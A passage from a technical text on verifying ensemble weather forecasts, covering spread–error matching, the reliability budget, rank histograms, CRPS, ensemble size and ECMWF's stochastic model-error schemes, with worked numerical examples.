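The match assumes that forecasts are right on average. If every member is too warm by b, the expected squared error of the mean becomes V(N + 1)/N + b², and the extra term can be mistaken for a lack of spread. For example, a large ensemble with a variance of 4 and a warm bias of 1.5 degrees has a spread of 2 degrees and a root-mean-square error of 2.5 degrees. A centre could make the figures agree by raising the spread to 2.5, but the forecasts would still be 1.5 degrees too warm and would now also be too uncertain. Rodwell (2016) warns of this kind of inflation in *Using ensemble data assimilation to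 diagnose flow-dependent forecast reliability*. The appropriate correction is to estimate b from the average error and subtract b² from the mean squared error.

Centres usually remove the bias from forecasts for several weeks or months ahead. They express the forecasts as anomalies, or differences from the average of the model's own forecasts for the same date in past years, and compare them with observed anomalies for the same years. Roberts and Leutbecher show that this step distorts the comparison, because the averages come from a limited number of years, Y. If the averages include the year of the forecast, they are pulled towards that year's weather, and the root-mean-square error is too small by a factor of √((Y − 1)/Y). If they leave that year out, their own sampling error adds to the forecast's, and the error is too large by a factor of √(Y/(Y − 1)). Even for a perfect ensemble, the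 ratio of spread to error can be wrong by about 12 per cent in either direction with five years, and by less than 3 per cent with 20.

A centre can multiply by the inverse factor or calculate a separate past average for each member. In the second method, each member's anomaly has the same sampling error as the observed one, so the spread rises or falls with the error and the ratio needs no correction. The anomalies of the ensemble mean stay the same.

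### Correcting for observation error

Forecasting centres never know the true state of the atmosphere. If they compare forecasts with observations that are right on average, and whose errors are independent of the forecast and have variance R, the measured mean squared error is too large by R, so they have to subtract R. This variance includes both instrument error and the difference in scale between observation and model. A thermometer measures one spot, while the model gives an average for a grid box several kilometres across, so the two would disagree even if both were perfect.

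The mismatch between station and grid box matters most at the start of the forecast. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. A reliable ensemble with a spread of 1 degree at day 1 then has a measured error of 1.8 degrees, so it appears to have little more than half the spread it needs. If its spread is 4 degrees at day 8, the measured error is 4.3 degrees, only about 7 per cent larger. Haiden compared ECMWF's temperature forecasts with observations from weather stations, with the analysis at the same stations, and with the model's own starting values there. The mismatch with the stations caused most of the squared error at short range, and errors at the scale of the grid caused most of it later.

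### The reliability budget

Rodwell, Lang and colleagues (2015), in *Reliability in ensemble data assimilation*, combined these corrections in one equation, the reliability budget. They designed it for the 12-hour forecasts in ECMWF's ensemble of data assimilations, at a lead time when nobody can ignore the errors of the observations:

Depar² = Bias² + EnsVar + ObsUnc² + Residual.

For one place and J forecasts, the terms are as follows.

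- Depar² is the average squared difference between the ensemble mean and the observation, multiplied by J/(J − 1).
- Bias² is the square of the average difference, also multiplied by J/(J − 1).
- EnsVar is the average ensemble variance with divisor N − 1, multiplied by (N + 1)/N.
- ObsUnc² is the error variance that the assimilation system assigns to the observations.
- The residual is whatever remains. A positive residual means that the ensemble has too little variance, or that the assumed observation error is too small.

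The factor J/(J − 1) is there for the same reason as the divisor N − 1. Depar² − Bias² is the variance of the differences about their own average, and without the factor it would be slightly too small.

Suppose that 100 forecasts with 50 members have an average squared departure of 5.0 square degrees, an average departure of 1 degree and an average ensemble variance of 2.5, and that the observations have an error variance of 1.0. The budget is then

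5.05 = 1.01 + 2.55 + 1.00 + 0.49.

Without corrections, the spread of 1.58 degrees would look 29 per cent too small for an error of 2.24 degrees. The corrections reduce the shortfall to 8 per cent. Even this may not come from the ensemble, because it would disappear if the observations had an error variance of 1.5 instead of 1.0.

Rodwell applied the budget to forecasts that started with a trough over the Rocky Mountains and unstable, thundery air ahead of it. Large clusters of thunderstorms often form in this situation and disturb the jet stream, and forecasts for Europe several days later are often poor. From November 2013 to May 2015, there were 54 such forecasts and about 1,000 others. Five days ahead, the squared error near western Europe was more than 15 per cent larger than in the other forecasts, but the ensemble variance was slightly smaller. This shortfall in variance was not statistically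 significant, and its cause is hard to find because errors from many sources have interacted by day 5.

The 12-hour budget was much clearer. Rodwell compared the short forecasts with winds measured by aircraft at about 12 kilometres. Around the Great Lakes, the ensemble variance was larger than usual in the thundery cases but still much too small, and the residual was about twice the variance. If the residual is all missing ensemble variance, the spread was less than 60 per cent of what it should have been. Rodwell thought it unlikely that the observation error was wrongly estimated, because aircraft winds are accurate and there were at least 60 reports per 12 hours in each box of 2 by 2 degrees. The likely causes are the ways the model represents thunderstorms and its own errors.

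*A Reliability Budget Analysis of CESM‐DART* (2020) applies the method to a prototype coupled ocean–atmosphere system. Where there were enough observations, the bias in the west–east wind was generally very small compared with the spread, but the residual was often the largest term, so correcting the bias would have done little for such a system.

The budget assumes that the bias is constant, which is often false over a year. Haiden shows that the bias of ECMWF's night-time temperature forecasts depends strongly on the season. If a model is 1 degree too warm in winter and 1 degree too cold in summer, its average error over the year is zero. The budget then leaves one square degree in the residual, where it looks like missing variance. Centres can reduce this problem by calculating the budget separately for each season or weather situation, as Rodwell did, though each budget then uses fewer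 forecasts.

### The trouble with verifying against an analysis

Observations leave large gaps, so centres usually verify global forecasts against an analysis, which gives a value for every grid point. The analysis has errors of its own, and they are not independent of the forecast's errors. If σ_f is the standard deviation of the forecast error, σ_a that of the analysis error, and ρ the correlation between them, the measured squared error is

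σ_f² + σ_a² − 2ρσ_fσ_a.

If a 12-hour forecast has σ_f = 1 degree, the analysis has σ_a = 0.8 degrees, and their errors are uncorrelated, the measured error is 1.28 degrees and a perfect ensemble appears to have too little spread. If the correlation is 0.8, the measured error is 0.6 degrees and the same ensemble appears to have far too much spread. A high correlation is plausible where observations are sparse, because the analysis there is mostly a short forecast by the same model. Once σ_f reaches 5 degrees, an independent analysis error of 0.8 degrees raises the measured error by only about 1 per cent.

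Rodwell suggests that the analysis error can be neglected from a lead time of perhaps two days. For shorter forecasts, a centre could add the variance of its perturbed analyses to the comparison. Rodwell chose to compare with observations instead, because assumptions about observation errors are more fundamental and the analysis itself depends on them.

The choice of what to verify against can change which centre appears to have the best forecasts. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, compared forecasts of tropical wind from several centres. ECMWF did not have the smallest two-day error at 850 hPa when they verified each centre against its own analysis, but it had the smallest error overall when they verified against balloon soundings. They point out that a smooth forecast and a smooth analysis can agree closely without being accurate, which makes the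 error look small.

### The rank histogram

The spread–error comparison uses only averages of squares, so it cannot detect, for example, that the truth falls too often just outside the members. The rank histogram checks positions directly by counting how often the truth falls in each place among the members, sorted from lowest to highest. The five members at 11, 13, 14, 16 and 21 °C leave six possible places: below 11, in one of the four gaps, or above 21. A temperature of 12 °C would have rank 2.

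When the truth and the five ensemble members are exchangeable, the truth is equally likely to take any of the six possible ranks. This cannot be checked from a single forecast, but over 600 forecasts each rank should occur about 100 times. Suppose the counts are instead 140, 85, 75, 80, 80 and 140. The truth has then fallen outside the range of the members in 47 per cent of cases, compared with the 33 per cent expected of a reliable ensemble. The usual test adds up the squared differences from 100 and divides by 100, which gives 48.5. If the forecasts are independent, a reliable ensemble would produce a value above 11.1 by chance in only about one test in 20.

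A U shape like this one usually means too little spread, a dome means too much, and a slope means the forecasts are too high or too low on average. If the centre uses observations in place of the truth, observation errors widen the range of outcomes and can produce a U even for a reliable ensemble. Adding random errors of the same size to the members before ranking can correct for this. A flat histogram is necessary for reliability but does not prove it, because faults can offset one another.

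### The continuous ranked probability score

The CRPS, the score used for the forecast skill horizon, is in the units of the forecast variable. For each possible value, it takes the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below that value and compares it with 1 if the outcome was at or below it, or 0 if not. It then squares these differences and integrates them over all values.

For the five members and an outcome of 12 °C, the calculation goes interval by interval:

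| Interval (°C) | Forecast probability | Outcome curve | Squared difference × width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–12 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 12–13 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 13–14 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 14–16 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 16–21 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.20 |

The score is the sum, 1.56 degrees. For a single forecast, the CRPS is the absolute error, so the mean of 15 °C alone would have scored 3 degrees. If the temperature had turned out to be exactly 15 °C, the ensemble would have scored 0.96 degrees and the single forecast zero, so the ensemble is better only on average over many forecasts.

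The CRPS can distinguish between forecasts that the spread–error comparison treats as equally good. Issuing the climatological distribution every day gives reliable forecasts whose spread matches their error, but both are large. If this distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 degrees, its average CRPS is 3.4 degrees, compared with 1.1 degrees for a reliable bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The CRPS is also a proper score, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by issuing the distribution they believe in. Statisticians can split the average CRPS into parts, one of which measures reliability much as the rank histogram does, but also accounts for the size of the gaps between members.

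ECMWF counts a 2-metre temperature forecast as a large error when its CRPS exceeds 5 degrees. Haiden and colleagues report that the share of such forecasts at day 5 outside the tropics fell from about 7 to 3 per cent over the last 20 years. The share is about twice as high in winter as in summer.

### What more members add

Leutbecher (2017), in *Ensemble size*, dates ECMWF's choice of 50 members to December 1996, and asks whether the benefits of adding more are really marginal. The CRPS helps to answer this, because it can also be written as

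CRPS = average |xᵢ − y| − ½ × average |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where y is the outcome and the last average runs over all N² pairs of members. In the example, this is 3.4 − 1.84 = 1.56. In N of the pairs, a member is paired with itself and the distance is zero, which makes the last term too small. For a reliable ensemble, the expected score is therefore 1 + 1/N times the score of an infinitely large one.

Going from 10 members to 50 improves the average CRPS by 7 per cent, from 50 to 100 by 1 per cent, and from 50 to infinity by 2 per cent. These gains are small compared with those from some improvements to the forecasting system. ECMWF's November 2024 upgrade improved the CRPS of northern winter temperature forecasts by 11 per cent at day 1 but by only 2 per cent at day 10, about as much as going from 50 members to infinity would have.

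A centre can also remove the effect of ensemble size from the score by leaving out the pairs that match a member with itself. This gives a fair score, which has the same expected value for any number of members. In the example, it is 3.4 − 2.3 = 1.1. Leutbecher concludes in *How many ensemble members are desirable?* that scientists can use fair scores to test model changes with fewer than ten members if they design the experiments carefully. This saves computing time, so they can test more changes. Forecast users could still benefit from more than 50 members.

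Larger ensembles most help users who are interested in rare events. If the true probability of an event is 10 per cent, 50 members typically give an estimate between 6 and 14 per cent, while 1,000 members give one between 9 and 11. Extreme values are harder to estimate than ordinary ones. For a bell curve, estimating the value exceeded in 1 per cent of cases as accurately as the median takes about nine times as many members.

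To study this without the limits of a weather model, Craig (2023) ran a 100,000-member ensemble of a toy model that represents a shallow layer of fluid, with a simple allowance for the heat released when clouds form. The forecast distribution had separate cloudy and clear parts, and rare values again needed larger ensembles for the same accuracy. Once an ensemble was large enough, its sampling error shrank in proportion to 1/√N. Craig also warned against estimating a small ensemble's sampling error by resampling its members, because this assumes they already represent the distribution well, and resampling 50 members without a flood cannot produce one.

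### Spread and error at ECMWF

Spread matches error much better at ECMWF now than it did in the first ensembles. Rodwell compared annual averages of both for 500 hPa height north of 30°N in 1996, 2005 and 2014. The error fell at every lead time, and the spread came closer to it. A 2007 revision of the model's physics contributed to the improvement by making the members diverge faster. Leutbecher explains that ECMWF could then start with perturbations 30 per cent smaller and still have the right spread several days ahead. The smaller perturbations removed most of the excess spread at the start of the forecast.

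For winter 2024–25, Haiden and colleagues compared the spread with the error of the ensemble mean at lead times from 1 to 15 days, over the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. For 500 hPa height, the two matched very well, about as closely as in earlier winters. For 850 hPa temperature, the spread was too small, and by more than before. They verified both variables against the analysis, so the results for the first day or two are the least certain. ECMWF's tuning of the starting perturbations also contributes to the match.

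That winter was the first after the November 2024 upgrade, Cycle 49r1, which changed several sources of spread. ECMWF used a finer grid for its data assimilations, replaced its method of representing model error, and reduced the singular-vector perturbations by 15 per cent to compensate. Before the upgrade, the ensemble had too much variance at the scale of individual depressions in the storm tracks, the belts where depressions usually travel. The upgrade reduced this excess by about 10 per cent. It also widened the spread of tropical cyclone intensity, which had been too narrow. The spread of cyclone positions had been slightly too small for a few years, but was slightly too large in the season that ended in May 2025.

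The new method also increased the spread of wind near the ground. This improved the forecasts on average, with the CRPS of wind speed at 10 metres in the northern winter falling by 12 per cent at day 1 and 6 per cent at day 10. But some members now had rather extreme winds, and Haiden and colleagues expected a later upgrade to reduce the spread somewhat.

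## Model errors that perturbed starting states miss

Perturbing the starting states cannot produce all the spread an ensemble needs, because the forecast model makes errors of its own. *Stochastic representations of model uncertainties at ECMWF* (Leutbecher, Lock and colleagues, 2017) defines model error as the error a forecast would still have if it started from the true state of the atmosphere. This definition is slightly ambiguous, because the model's grid cannot hold the full true state and there is more than one way to reduce that state to the grid.

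Many of these errors come from processes smaller than a grid box. The model represents these processes with parametrisations, formulas that estimate the average effect of clouds, turbulence or small hills from the wind, temperature and humidity of the whole box. The usual formula for deep convection is based on the assumption that a box contains many rising plumes in balance with their surroundings. Leutbecher and Palmer point out that in very active regions a single large storm complex may fill the box, and its heating can then differ a good deal from the formula's estimate.

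### Errors that cancel between members

Let **e** be the error of one member and **ε** the rate at which the model goes wrong in the present weather. While **e** is small,

d**e**/dt = J**e** + **ε**.

Two members in nearly the same state have nearly the same **ε**. It therefore drops out of their difference **d**, which obeys

d**d**/dt = J**d**.

The members move away from the truth together, and the spread contains only the growth of the starting perturbations.

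In a simple example with one variable, the height of the 500 hPa surface, small errors grow at 0.35 per day, doubling every two days. The analysis is typically wrong by 10 metres, and the model adds an error of 2 metres a day, which keeps its sign during one forecast but varies randomly between forecasts. After four days, the starting error has grown to 40.6 metres and the accumulated model error to 17.5 metres. If the two are independent, the typical forecast error is √(40.6² + 17.5²) = 44.2 metres. An ensemble whose starting perturbations match the analysis error perfectly, but which does not represent model error, has a spread of only 40.6 metres, 8 per cent too little.

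The model error grows so much because each day's contribution becomes a starting error for the rest of the forecast. If **ε** were the same on every date, it would produce a constant bias, which a centre could subtract. An ensemble has to represent the part of **ε** that changes with the weather situation.

### Smooth weather maps and narrow ensembles

A model can also have too little spread because its weather is too smooth. Models contain numerical damping, which keeps the calculation stable by weakening the smallest features, and a coarse grid leaves out small features altogether. Hacker and Baumhefner, in *Flow-dependent calibration of ensemble spread using forecast spectra*, derive the consequence. Let P and Q be the amplitudes of waves of a given length in two members. If damping multiplies both by a factor R, the squared difference between them becomes

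(RP − RQ)² = R²(P − Q)²,

so the spread at that wavelength shrinks by the factor R.

A common smoother replaces each grid value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. For waves four grid lengths long, R is 0.5, so the smoother removes half of the spread. R is 0.85 for waves of eight grid lengths and 0.98 for waves of twenty.

Damping slows the growth of the spread and lowers the level at which it saturates. Once the members have become unrelated, their variance equals the variance of the model's own weather. If that variance is 10 per cent too small, the spread will saturate 5 per cent too low, however good the starting perturbations were. When Hacker and Baumhefner applied the smoother to artificial data whose errors doubled every two days, the spread grew more slowly and levelled off at a lower value. The loss of spread was smaller when the smoother acted only on the shortest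 waves, which contain little energy and saturate early.

They then tested the relation with a full weather model of the northern hemisphere on a 90-kilometre grid. They treated the normal version as the truth and made a second version with extra diffusion. In six independent cases, they calculated R at each lead time from the two control forecasts and used it to correct the spread of the damped ensemble. The corrected spread agreed with that of the undamped ensemble. Against a third model with very different errors, the correction was incomplete. The method recovers the spread lost to damping, but not the spread missing for other reasons. For real forecasts, it would also need a reliable estimate of how variable the atmosphere is at each scale.

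Hacker and Baumhefner also attribute part of the fall in estimated error doubling times since the 1960s to better representation of small scales. Early models made the atmosphere look more predictable than it is, partly because they were too smooth.

### Lorenz's comparison of two growth rates

Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, found a way to estimate how much of the actual forecast error comes from the model, using forecasts that ECMWF had already made. Monday's one-day forecast and Tuesday's analysis are two slightly different estimates of Tuesday's weather. ECMWF had run the model forward from both, so the archive also held two forecasts for Wednesday, two for Thursday and so on. Both runs use the same equations, so the rate at which they separate is the rate at which errors grow from differences in the starting state alone.

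Let E_jk be the root-mean-square difference between the j-day and k-day forecasts for the same date, where the analysis counts as the zero-day forecast. The values E₀₁, E₀₂, E₀₃, … are the actual forecast errors, and E₀₁, E₁₂, E₂₃, … measure how forecasts started a day apart diverge. Both sequences start at E₀₁ and would match throughout if the model were perfect, so Lorenz attributed the gap between them to errors in the model.

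Lorenz used global 500 hPa heights for the 100 days from 1 December 1980. The actual forecast error and the divergence between paired forecasts both started at 25 metres. The divergence took about 3.5 days to double. A logistic curve fitted to all the pairs gave a doubling time of 2.4 days for very small differences and a ceiling of about 110 metres. The actual error grew roughly twice as fast as the divergence at the same size.

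Some of that excess came from errors in the forecasts' means and standard deviations. When Lorenz adjusted every wave component to match the analyses in both, the actual error grew more slowly and the forecasts diverged faster, with a doubling time of 2.16 days. For the northern hemisphere alone, which had more observations and was in its stormier season, the doubling time was 1.85 days. After these steps, reducing the actual error growth by 25 per cent would have matched it to the divergence between forecasts. Lorenz concluded that a better model could make ten-day forecasts as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time, even without more accurate one-day forecasts.

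The adjustment was probably somewhat too favourable, because Lorenz estimated and tested it on the same 100 days. He also expected the divergence to change as models improved. A more realistic model may amplify small errors faster. The divergence would then rise towards the actual error as the actual error falls, and the possible improvement would be smaller than the gap between them suggested.

Leutbecher and Palmer repeated the comparison for the northern hemisphere with the 180 pairs of forecasts from the winter of 2005–06 that started 12 hours apart instead of 24, and whose differences doubled in about two days. A large fraction of the actual error now appeared to come from the growth of errors in the starting state, and the rest from model error. They warn that the result may depend on the choice of starting difference, because a 12-hour forecast minus an analysis may have a different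 pattern from the unknown error of the analysis and therefore grow at a different rate.

The starting difference also contains 12 hours of model error, which the method counts as error in the starting state. The analysis contains further model error, and Lorenz noted that analyses in regions with few observations are biased towards that forecast. The comparison can therefore understate the model's share of the error. A model that is too smooth has the opposite effect, because its forecasts diverge too slowly and make the gap between the curves look larger. The two curves alone are not enough to determine which effect is stronger.

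The answer also depends on the variable. The height of the 500 hPa surface is smooth and relatively easy to predict. According to *Role of the metric in forecast error growth* (Orrell, 2002), model error is the main contributor to forecast error when error is measured by total energy, which combines wind and temperature. Lorenz had a similar reservation about tropical cloud and rain. *Perspective Paper on Lorenz (1982)* (Magnusson, 2026) applies Lorenz's method to recent ECMWF forecasts and finds that they have improved substantially but still have considerable errors near the ground.

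### The shortage of spread in the 2000s

In the mid-2000s the three main global ensembles, those of ECMWF, Canada and the United States, all had too little spread after about day 5, according to a comparison of ten-member ensembles for May to July 2002. *Assessment of the status of global ensemble prediction*, an earlier version of that study by Buizza, Houtekamer and colleagues, concluded that none of the three could simulate all sources of forecast uncertainty. In every system, the error of the ensemble mean grew faster than the spread. The US ensemble, which had no model perturbations, had the slowest growth of spread after the first day and gained the least from averaging its members at longer lead times.

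Leutbecher and Palmer considered poorly represented model error a possible explanation for the shortfall in spread. The comparison could not prove this, because each centre also had its own model, and some models generate more active weather than others. The small ensembles also exaggerated the shortfall, since even a perfectly reliable ten-member ensemble can have a spread up to about a tenth smaller than the error of its mean.

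ECMWF has largely eliminated the shortage of spread in its forecasts of the large-scale flow. By the winter of 2024–25, its ensemble spread matched the error for 500 hPa height, though not yet for 850 hPa temperature. The improvement came from more accurate forecasts, a more active model and the random perturbations described next.

### Scaling the physics at random

At every time step, the model adds up the changes that its parametrisations calculate for each variable. Meteorologists call this rate of change the physics tendency. In October 1998 ECMWF began to multiply it by a random factor that differed between members:

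perturbed tendency = (1 + μr) × calculated tendency.

Here r is the random number, and μ is a fixed factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the perturbation at some heights. If the parametrisations warm a layer by 4 degrees a day, the member warms it by 6 degrees a day when μr is 0.5 and by 2 when μr is −0.5.

*Stochastic Parametrization and Model Uncertainty* (Palmer, Buizza and colleagues, 2009) describes the original version. The computer drew r with equal probability from between −0.5 and 0.5, separately for temperature, humidity and each of the two wind components. Each value applied to the whole column of air above a 10-by-10-degree box for six time steps, or three hours in the 50-kilometre model. Buizza and colleagues report that the scheme increased the spread at day 7 by about 6 per cent in the late-1990s ensemble.

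The pattern changed abruptly at the edges of the boxes, which no real error would do. The revised scheme uses one smooth random pattern for all four variables. The values follow a bell curve, and each wave component of the pattern keeps part of its previous value at every step and receives some new noise. Since 2010 ECMWF has added three such patterns together:

| Pattern | Standard deviation of r | Correlation distance | Correlation time |
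|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.52 | 500 km | 6 hours |
| Medium | 0.18 | 1,000 km | 3 days |
| Slow | 0.06 | 2,000 km | 30 days |

The sum has a standard deviation of about 0.55. The scheme limits it to between −1 and 1, a range it would otherwise exceed about 7 per cent of the time, so that a perturbation never turns a warming into a cooling. The scheme does not perturb tendencies in the stratosphere, where they are mostly radiative and fairly accurate, or in the lowest 300 metres, where perturbing them made the model unstable.

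Palmer and colleagues tested several versions in 50-member ensembles on 20 winter and 20 summer dates, giving each version the same starting perturbations, and compared temperature at 850 hPa. The revised versions had slightly more spread than the original outside the tropics and considerably more in the tropics, and spread and error agreed better in every region. In the tropics, the error of the ensemble mean also fell.

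Random noise can make the ensemble mean more accurate. It could not do so in a linear model, because noise with an average of zero would average out. In a nonlinear model, noise can shift the average state, which may offset part of the model's bias. Noise also makes members differ in unpredictable features, and averaging then smooths those features out.

The scheme takes less than 2 per cent of the computing time in its basic form, but it relies on the crude assumption that the error is proportional to the net tendency. If thunderstorms warm a layer by 10 degrees a day and radiation cools it by the same amount, the net tendency is zero and the scheme perturbs nothing. Yet if each process had an independent error of 30 per cent, the uncertainty in the net tendency would be 4.2 degrees a day. The scheme also cannot alter the shape of a heating profile, since it multiplies nearly the whole column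 by the same number, and it treats heating by thunderstorms and cooling under a clear sky as equally uncertain. Leutbecher and colleagues describe an experimental variant with separate random numbers for six groups of processes, which increased the spread in regions with a lot of convection.

Random scaling can also disturb the model's climate. In ten-year runs of a climate model related to ECMWF's, it systematically dried the air. The gap between global precipitation and evaporation grew from 0.016 to 0.16 millimetres a day, and the net energy flux at the surface changed by 3.2 watts per square metre, about as much as the present warming effect of the long-lived greenhouse gases people have added. In November 2016 ECMWF introduced a correction that keeps the global total of each perturbed tendency equal to that of the unperturbed one. With the correction, forecast scores stayed about the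 same or improved slightly.

### Random parameters

Parametrisations contain parameters that nobody can measure directly, such as the rate at which a rising cloud mixes with the air around it. A centre can give each member different values of these parameters. In the simplest design, a member keeps its values everywhere and for the whole run. Leutbecher and Palmer give tripling the mixing rate as an example. Up to 2007, most such ensembles were used to study climate change, and nobody had compared the method with the alternatives.

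Canada's 2002 ensemble applied the idea to the surface by giving each member random fields of sea temperature, reflectivity and roughness that stayed constant through the forecast. Other scientists varied the parameters during the run, with the same kind of smooth random pattern used to scale the tendencies.

The method that ECMWF introduced in November 2024 belongs to this family. It varies parameters and other uncertain quantities inside the individual parametrisations, and the model then calculates a consistent set of tendencies from them. *Stochastic representation of model uncertainties at ECMWF*, a March 2021 presentation by Leutbecher, Lang and colleagues (2021), still listed scaled tendencies as the operational scheme. The spread of wind near the ground widened after the 2024 change, as expected, because the old scheme was switched off there.

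### Returning energy to the resolved flow

Scaled tendencies and random parameters vary what the parametrisations do, whereas backscatter schemes add a process that conventional parametrisations leave out. In the real atmosphere, most of the energy that large eddies lose to small ones dissipates, but a fraction returns to the larger scales. A model's damping removes energy near the grid scale without returning any of it.

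A backscatter scheme estimates how much energy the model is dissipating and feeds a fraction of it back as small random rotations of the wind. One version at ECMWF generated the random pattern for these rotations by applying simple rules to neighbouring cells. In another, each wave component of the pattern kept part of its previous value and received new noise, so the designers could choose the correlation time and the amount of energy at every scale.

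According to the Met Office, it began using a backscatter scheme in 2006 and the Canadian service did so in 2007. ECMWF added one to its ensemble in November 2010. In ensemble tests at ECMWF, a simplified scheme increased the spread, reduced the error of the mean and improved the probability scores, above all in the tropics. Backscatter also reduced some persistent errors in how often climate models produce blocking. It restores variability that damping has removed, so it is a more direct remedy for the lack of spread that Hacker and Baumhefner describe than a change to the rain or radiation formulas would be.

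### Combining several models

Different centres have developed their models partly independently, so the models' errors differ. Combining several models in one ensemble therefore lets the spread reflect some of the model error. The choice of models can be compared to a random draw, but it isn't random, and each model's errors persist through the forecast and from one forecast to the next.

Ziehmann (2000), in *Comparison of a single-model EPS with a multi-model ensemble*, tested the idea when ECMWF's ensemble still perturbed only the starting states. The study compared ECMWF's 50-member ensemble with a four-member ensemble made up of the ordinary single forecasts from ECMWF, the UK, Germany and the United States. The smaller ensemble had only three members after day 3 because the US forecasts were missing. The comparison used 500 hPa heights at 45 points over Europe for January to March and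 May to July 1997.

The mean of the four models' forecasts had a smaller error than the mean of the 50-member ECMWF ensemble up to day 4 in summer and day 5 in winter. Sampling error alone would have favored the larger ensemble, and its greater bias did not fully explain the result. But the spread of the four forecasts was less informative about the error. At day 3 in winter, the correlation between spread and error at the best points was slightly above 0.6 for the ECMWF ensemble and only 0.4 for the four models.

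The test does not isolate model error, because each of the four forecasts also started from its own analysis and the single forecasts generally used finer grids than the ensemble. A spread computed from four members is also a very noisy estimate, which lowers its correlation with the error regardless of which models are used.

From August 1999, the Canadian centre ran eight ensemble members with one model and eight with another, using different combinations of parametrisations that experts had judged about equally good. According to Buizza and colleagues, the second model improved the rank histograms and the relation between spread and error for 500 hPa height. It also made the system harder to maintain, because staff had to keep two models up to date.

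Part of the spread in a multi-model ensemble is constant because the models have different biases. If half the members are always 1 degree too warm and the other half 1 degree too cold, the difference adds 1 square degree to the variance every day, in settled and unsettled weather alike. The biases also let a user tell the members apart, so the members are not exchangeable. If all the models treat a process wrongly in the same way, a limited number of models can leave out the right answer.

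### Larger starting perturbations

The crudest remedy is to enlarge the perturbations of the starting state without changing the model. The Canadian and US centres both did this in their 2002 ensembles. The method needs no new random numbers and keeps the spatial correlations of the original perturbations.

In the example with a starting error of 10 metres, an ensemble needs starting perturbations of 10.9 metres to have the right spread on day 4. The spread is then 9 per cent too large at the start and still 5 per cent too large on day 2. After day 4 it becomes too small, because model error keeps adding to the forecast error. This fits the results from the US ensemble, where larger perturbations made forecasts slightly worse in the first days and better later.

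### Matching the error for the wrong reason

On day 4 of the example, a centre can get a spread of 44.2 metres either by perturbing the model correctly or by inflating the starting states. The usual comparison of spread with error cannot distinguish between the two at that lead time. The same danger arises whenever a centre adjusts a random scheme until the spread matches the error, because more noise raises the spread whether or not it resembles the model's errors.

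ECMWF's original scaling scheme improved the probability forecasts but distorted the rainfall. Falls of more than 30 millimetres in six hours became about three times as frequent as in the unperturbed model in the tropics and 1.5 times as frequent elsewhere (Leutbecher, 2009). The extra downpours were most likely spurious, because unperturbed runs on finer grids had agreed well with satellite estimates up to 40 millimetres in six hours. One cause was the use of separate random numbers for temperature and humidity, which can push the air into combinations that the model would not produce by itself. With a single random number for all variables, heavy rain was much less exaggerated.

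Tests by Palmer and colleagues show that tuning an ensemble by its scores can mislead. Versions with more spread also had more skillful probability forecasts, so the version with the strongest noise, with a standard deviation of 0.75, looked best. But the versions with weaker noise produced heavy rain closer to the unperturbed model's. When an ensemble is too narrow, extra spread from almost any source improves its scores, even if that source gives some users a false risk of flooding.

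It is safer to measure the model's errors and design the noise to resemble them. *Constraining stochastic parametrisation schemes using high-resolution simulations* (2019) argues that every random scheme should begin with an identified source of error. One way to measure such errors is to run a model with a grid fine enough to represent large clouds directly, average its tendencies over boxes the size of the forecast model's, and compare the averages with the parametrisations' output for the same boxes. The scatter between the two gives the typical size of the parametrisations' errors.

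Results from this method only partly support ECMWF's scaled tendencies. Palmer and colleagues cite work by Shutts and Palmer in which the scatter made a standard deviation of 0.5 or more look realistic. But the scheme requires the scatter to vanish when the calculated tendency is zero, and it did not. Shutts and Pallarès later found that the scatter depended on the calculated tendency in different ways for convection and radiation.

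Random noise may not have the intended effect in a model even when its statistics come from measurements. *A stochastic kinetic energy backscatter algorithm*, an ECMWF memorandum, cites experiments by Lin and Neelin with random convection in the tropics. In those experiments, the model's own response near the grid scale made it difficult to get the desired variability of rainfall.

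## How spread can match error in an unreliable ensemble

A centre that adjusts its random noise until spread equals error assumes that this equality indicates a reliable ensemble. Dirkson and Buehner show that this assumption can fail even with unlimited forecasts, an exactly known truth and no average bias. If the members vary by the wrong amount from one date to the next and also resemble each other to the wrong degree, the two faults can cancel, so that spread still equals error.

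### Three conditions for exchangeability

Nobody can check every statistic that might tell the truth apart from the members. Dirkson and Buehner restrict themselves to means, variances and covariances, and ask when members and truth are exchangeable in these respects, or "up to second order". Take one place, one lead time and many dates. Let μ_x and σ_x² be the climatological mean and variance of a member, and μ_y and σ_y² those of the truth. Let C_xx be the covariance between two members, and C_xy the covariance between a member and the truth. (The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their departures from their own means, so it is large when both tend to be high on the same dates.) The conditions are:

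1. Equal climatological means, μ_x = μ_y. The members are right on average.
2. Equal climatological variances, σ_x² = σ_y². A member varies from date to date as much as the real weather does.
3. Equal covariances, C_xx = C_xy. A member follows the truth as closely as it follows another member.

The covariance condition is easier to understand in terms of correlations. Let r = C_xx/σ_x² be the correlation between two members, and R = C_xy/(σ_xσ_y) the correlation between a member and the truth. Meteorologists call r the potential predictability and R the actual predictability. If the variances are equal, the covariances are equal exactly when r = R.

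The average ensemble variance follows from these quantities. With the divisor N − 1, its expected value is

σ_x² − C_xx = σ_x²(1 − r).

If a temperature has a climatological standard deviation of 4 degrees, the spread is 0.9 degrees when members correlate at 0.95, as they might early in the forecast, and 2.5 degrees when the correlation has dropped to 0.6. When the correlation reaches zero, the spread saturates at 4 degrees.

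### How the faults cancel

The mean of a large ensemble keeps only the variations that the members share, so its variance over the dates is C_xx. Its expected squared error is

C_xx + σ_y² − 2C_xy + (μ_x − μ_y)².

Subtracting this from the average ensemble variance gives Dirkson and Buehner's result:

variance − squared error = −(μ_x − μ_y)² + (σ_x² − σ_y²) − 2(C_xx − C_xy).

The usual factor (N + 1)/N on the variance makes the formula exact for small ensembles too. Spread matches error whenever the three terms add up to zero. They do so if all three conditions hold, because every bracket is then zero, but nonzero terms can also cancel in infinitely many ways. The reliability budget removes only the mean bias, so the other two terms can still cancel.

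Dirkson and Buehner tested this with simulated forecasts from a joint bell-shaped distribution, using 50 members and 100,000 cases. The truth had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each member correlated with it at 0.9. They built three unreliable ensembles in which the terms cancel:

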